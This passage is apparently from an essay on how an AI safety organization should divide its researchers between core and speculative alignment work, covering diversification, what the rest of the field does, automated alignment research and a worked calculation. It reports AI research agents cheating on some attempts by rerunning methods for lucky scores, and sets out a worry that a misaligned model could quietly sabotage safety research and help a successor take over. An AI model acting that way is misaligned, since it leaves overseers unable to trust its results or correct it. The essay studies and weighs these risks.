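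Diminishing returns are a more ordinary reason to spread money. Karnofsky guessed that, for some causes, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. He imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Dividing the money evenly would do 14 units of good, compared with 10 from putting everything into the best. If returns follow a smooth curve that fits his guess, giving about 53 percent to the best worldview and 5 percent to each of the others would do nearly 16. But a safety organization can make this usual comparison of marginal returns without the idea of worldviews.

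Nuño Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* shows that keeping each cause's budget the same every year can also waste money by every cause's standards. Suppose an extra researcher would produce either two units of progress on core work or one on speculative work this year, and that these numbers are reversed next year. Moving one person from speculative to core work this year, and one from core to speculative work next year, would gain a unit of each, but a fixed ratio rules this out.

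Critics of Sempere's argument replied that each cause could save or borrow between years, but that people worried about AI might become more alarmed every year, keep borrowing from the farm animal budget and never repay it. Separate budgets exist partly to protect the other causes if those people are wrong about AI. Another critic noted that organizations can't hire and keep staff if their funding swings between $20 million and $300 million. Both points apply to a speculative research team, so a safety organization might allow trades between budgets but limit their size and rebalance only every few years.

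In *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving now lists global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and a fourth worldview that includes animals. It divides money according to how credible it finds each one, without a precise formula, and thinks smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on a single area. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), so it can fund the best opportunities in one area and still have money left. A safety organization with 50 researchers can rarely do that, so diversification is a weak reason for it to do a bit of everything.

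### What the rest of the field is doing

An organization's best share depends on how many people elsewhere already do speculative work. Suppose 15 percent of a field's 1,000 researchers, or 150 people, should do such work, and the organization employs 50 of the 1,000. If only 50 people elsewhere do it, all 50 of the organization's researchers should. If 120 people elsewhere do it, the organization should assign 30, and if 150 do, it should assign none.

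The organization should copy the field's ideal of 15 percent only if 142 or 143 people elsewhere already do speculative work. Few organizations should therefore use the field's ideal ratio as their own, even if everyone agrees on it.

This calculation assumes that everyone is equally good at both kinds of work. The assumption matters less when the shortage is larger. With logarithmic returns and only 50 people elsewhere, all 50 of the organization's researchers should still switch even if they would be only half as productive at speculative work. With 120 elsewhere, a productivity loss of just 20 percent reduces the number who should switch from 30 to four or five.

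Organizations also differ in their access to models. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A company team can study unreleased models, while an outside group often can't, so the company has an advantage in any agenda that needs them. Mathematical theory doesn't need such access, which is a good reason for outside groups to do more of it. A team with rare access to the newest models would waste that access by moving half its people to work they could do anywhere, unless nobody else was doing that work.

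Organizations that make the same judgment at the same time can also overshoot. If speculative work has 50 researchers and needs 100 more, and five organizations of 50 researchers each respond by moving everyone, the field ends up with 300 people on speculative work instead of 150. The organizations could avoid this by publishing their plans or by agreeing to move 20 people each.

Shared opinions cause a related problem. The 17 experts interviewed in 2023 and 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed about which mistakes the field had made, but too little independent thought was one of their more common answers. If ten organizations choose an agenda because they read the same persuasive essay, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the essay itself. An organization with an unusual reason to think an agenda is promising adds more by pursuing it than an eleventh organization adds by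 choosing the same agenda as the other ten.

### What automated research changes

AI agents can now do some alignment research by themselves, which changes what human researchers should do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could do. The agents closed 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it brought no significant improvement.

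In a broader experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026, agents reduced ten measurable failures. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a search could last up to 48 hours.

The researchers took several precautions against misleading results. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another AI checked the agents' code before each attempt. The researchers also tested the winning methods on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about, on larger models, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

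Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. On deception, the agents averaged 85 percent, compared with 20 percent for the average human proposal. Comparing averages somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because their best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

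More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that human guidance didn't help. The 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea had similar results to the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 percent of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released.

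The agents relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98 percent of their proposals used one published technique, and removing the literature review lowered their score from 29 to 21 percent, though in only one run. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. With the winning methods, the score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, sometimes by around 10 points, but the test was too small to tell whether the drops were real.

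One reading of these results is that people should leave measurable problems to AI agents and move to work that is hard to measure. Wen and colleagues argued for this in April, writing that time spent on well-specified problems takes researchers away from "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". The August experiment strengthens the argument, since agents can't improve a score that doesn't exist. Some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues warn that others may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow.

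But people who move away from measurable problems need not move to speculative agendas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that evaluation, rather than ideas, may become the bottleneck. Someone who turns a vaguely understood failure into a reliable test gives the agents something to work on, and may know within weeks whether the test works. This could be the best job for many of the people automation frees, and much of it is core or adjacent work.

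The opposite reading is that speculative work should wait for better AI. Suppose an agenda would take a team five years, and AI that makes such research ten times as fast arrives in three. The team would finish in 3.2 years if it started now and in 3.5 if it waited for the AI, so three years of work would bring the result forward by less than four months. Starting now would save a year and a half if the AI only doubled the team's speed, or if the tenfold speedup took six years to arrive.

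Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He would first use AI for experimental alignment research, including work on better ways to check what AI systems produce, and then use those methods to help with research that is harder to evaluate. This order makes sense if the checking methods improve before anyone needs the harder research.

Hubinger supports automating as much alignment research as possible but gives four reasons for people to keep working on the hard parts. Automation will probably be gradual, so people may still have to do much of the hard research themselves. Making the automated researcher trustworthy may require solving some of the hard problems first. People who have never worked on those problems won't know what to ask for or whether the answers are good. And a company in a race may not have time at the end for all the work it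 has put off.

The third reason is the best argument for keeping at least a small team on a speculative agenda even if AI will later do most of the work, but it doesn't require a large team. The case for waiting depends mainly on how much AI will speed up research that is hard to grade, but both experiments used problems with a score.

### The case for a large share and the case for a small one

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made one of the strongest cases for giving speculative agendas a large share. He wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* that almost nobody seemed to be working on the technical challenges he considered most central. He expected that once an AI became generally capable, its abilities would carry over to new situations much better than its alignment, and many of its safety properties would break. In a second essay, he reviewed research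 proposals of the time to explain why he thought this problem was neglected.

If he is right, much core work will stop being useful when people need it most. If the gain from core work in the table's moderate scenario is lowered from 2.0 to 0.2, the field's best speculative share rises from 24 to 52 percent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, made a similar objection when Hubinger wrote that he might trust the values of Claude 3 Opus, if the model could fully think them through, slightly more than those of a typical person. Yudkowsky replied that the model had come "not more than one millionth" of the way to such values. He compared Hubinger to the builders of BACON, an early program that looked for patterns in numbers, and said those builders had thought they were much closer to an artificial scientist than they were.

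But a problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* agrees that most technical safety work misses the hard part but notes that people disagree about what the hard part is. If there are five incompatible accounts of it, research based on at least four of them will probably solve the wrong problem. Anthropic argued in 2023 that researchers who rely on theory alone can easily fixate on problems that never arise and miss ones that do. Several experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* also thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, though nobody from Soares's institute was available for an interview.

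The argument for a small share assumes that people can learn from mistakes. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind prefers quick feedback even if advanced AI is 20 years away. A researcher who replied to Hubinger's essay went further and argued that alignment was already on track. If one model turns out badly, the researcher wrote, companies can fix the next one, just as engineers learn from a bridge that falls. Each well-aligned model can help supervise a slightly smarter successor, and detectors that read a model's internal activity have caught deception in experiments. The researcher concluded that Anthropic should continue, but that "the rest of us should go do something else".

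Hubinger agreed that current investment was working for now. His main worry was that a misaligned model would quietly sabotage safety research. Even a model that couldn't take over the world itself could help build a successor that shares its goals and leave the takeover to that successor. He also argued that because AI improves exponentially, each model will exceed the last by a larger amount, making it harder for the previous model to supervise the new one.

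The two sides disagree most about whether people will still be able to see and correct their mistakes. If they will, core work keeps improving and a small speculative share is enough. Otherwise, some research has to succeed before anyone can test it on the systems that matter. Experience with current models supports the first view for those models, but good results until alignment breaks are consistent even with Soares's theory. Good test scores should therefore make an organization somewhat more optimistic, but not enough to bring its speculative share close to zero.

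### A calculation for one organization

A hypothetical independent organization has 50 of the 1,000 researchers in its field. It accepts the table of scenarios, so it puts the field's best share for speculative work at 24 percent before any discount for a deadline. It expects core work to take one year and speculative work five, puts the median deadline at five years, and assumes that research finished after the deadline has no value. The deadline discount lowers the best share to about 15 percent. The organization counts 120 people elsewhere working on agendas it considers speculative.

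If all its researchers were equally good at both kinds of work, about 30 should do speculative work. But people differ. Suppose the best-suited person would be 1.2 times as productive at speculative work as at core work, the least suited would contribute nothing to it, and the others are spread evenly in between. The organization should move people in order of suitability for as long as

*q* · *b*/speculative > *a*/core

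where *q* is the next person's productivity at speculative work relative to core work, *a* and *b* are the weights after the deadline discount, and "core" and "speculative" are the effort of the whole field. It should stop at 14 people, or 28 percent.

The table changes one input at a time and repeats the calculation.

| Input | Original value | Alternatives | People on speculative work |
|---|---|---|---|
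| Gain from doubling speculative work if alignment is hard | 1.2 points | 0.4 or 3.6 points | 0 or 34 |
| Effect of automation on what a person adds | None | Halves it for speculative work, or for core work | 0 or 30 |
| People elsewhere on speculative work | 120 | 180 or 60 | 0 or 29 |
| Chance that alignment is hard | 15% | 10% or 34% | 6 or 29 |
| Median deadline | 5 years | 3 or 14 years | 3 or 23 |
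| Relative productivity of the best-suited person | 1.2 | 0.8 or 1.6 | 2 or 21 |
| Value of late research | None | Half | 23 |
| Returns | Logarithmic | Square root, with the same gain from a doubling | 16 |

The answer depends most on how much speculative work would help if alignment is hard. This is partly because the range for that estimate is so wide, but nobody has data that would justify a much narrower one. The answer depends almost as much on which of the two readings of automated research is right. If people become less useful for core work, 30 of the 50 people should do speculative work, but if AI will soon redo speculative work cheaply, none should.

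The number of people working on speculative agendas elsewhere matters nearly as much as the probability that alignment is hard, and is far easier to find out. Asking other groups for a few weeks what they are working on and plan to start could improve the decision more than months of debate about that probability. The organization has to use the same definition of "speculative" when it counts these people and when it estimates the value of their work. If it includes all ambitious interpretability in one step and only theory in the other, it could easily change the count from 29 people to none by mistake.

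Fifty people are too few to change the field's marginal returns very much, so the choice depends on what another person would add now. The curve of returns hardly matters here, though it matters a lot when one organization divides a whole field's effort.

The organization doesn't need to get the number exactly right. With the original inputs, assigning anywhere from 10 to 20 people achieves at least 85 percent of the possible gain over assigning none. A 10 percent rule would assign five people and achieve about 60 percent of that gain. Assigning all 50 would be worse than assigning none, because so many of them would be bad at the work.

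If the organization thinks the three values for the gain from speculative work are equally likely, it should use their average, about 1.7 points, and assign 22 people. A reasonable range is therefore 10 to 22 people, or 20 to 44 percent. This range applies to this organization in a field that is short of speculative researchers. If 60 more people took up such work elsewhere, the organization's best number would fall to zero, and it should let its current speculative projects finish and start no new ones.
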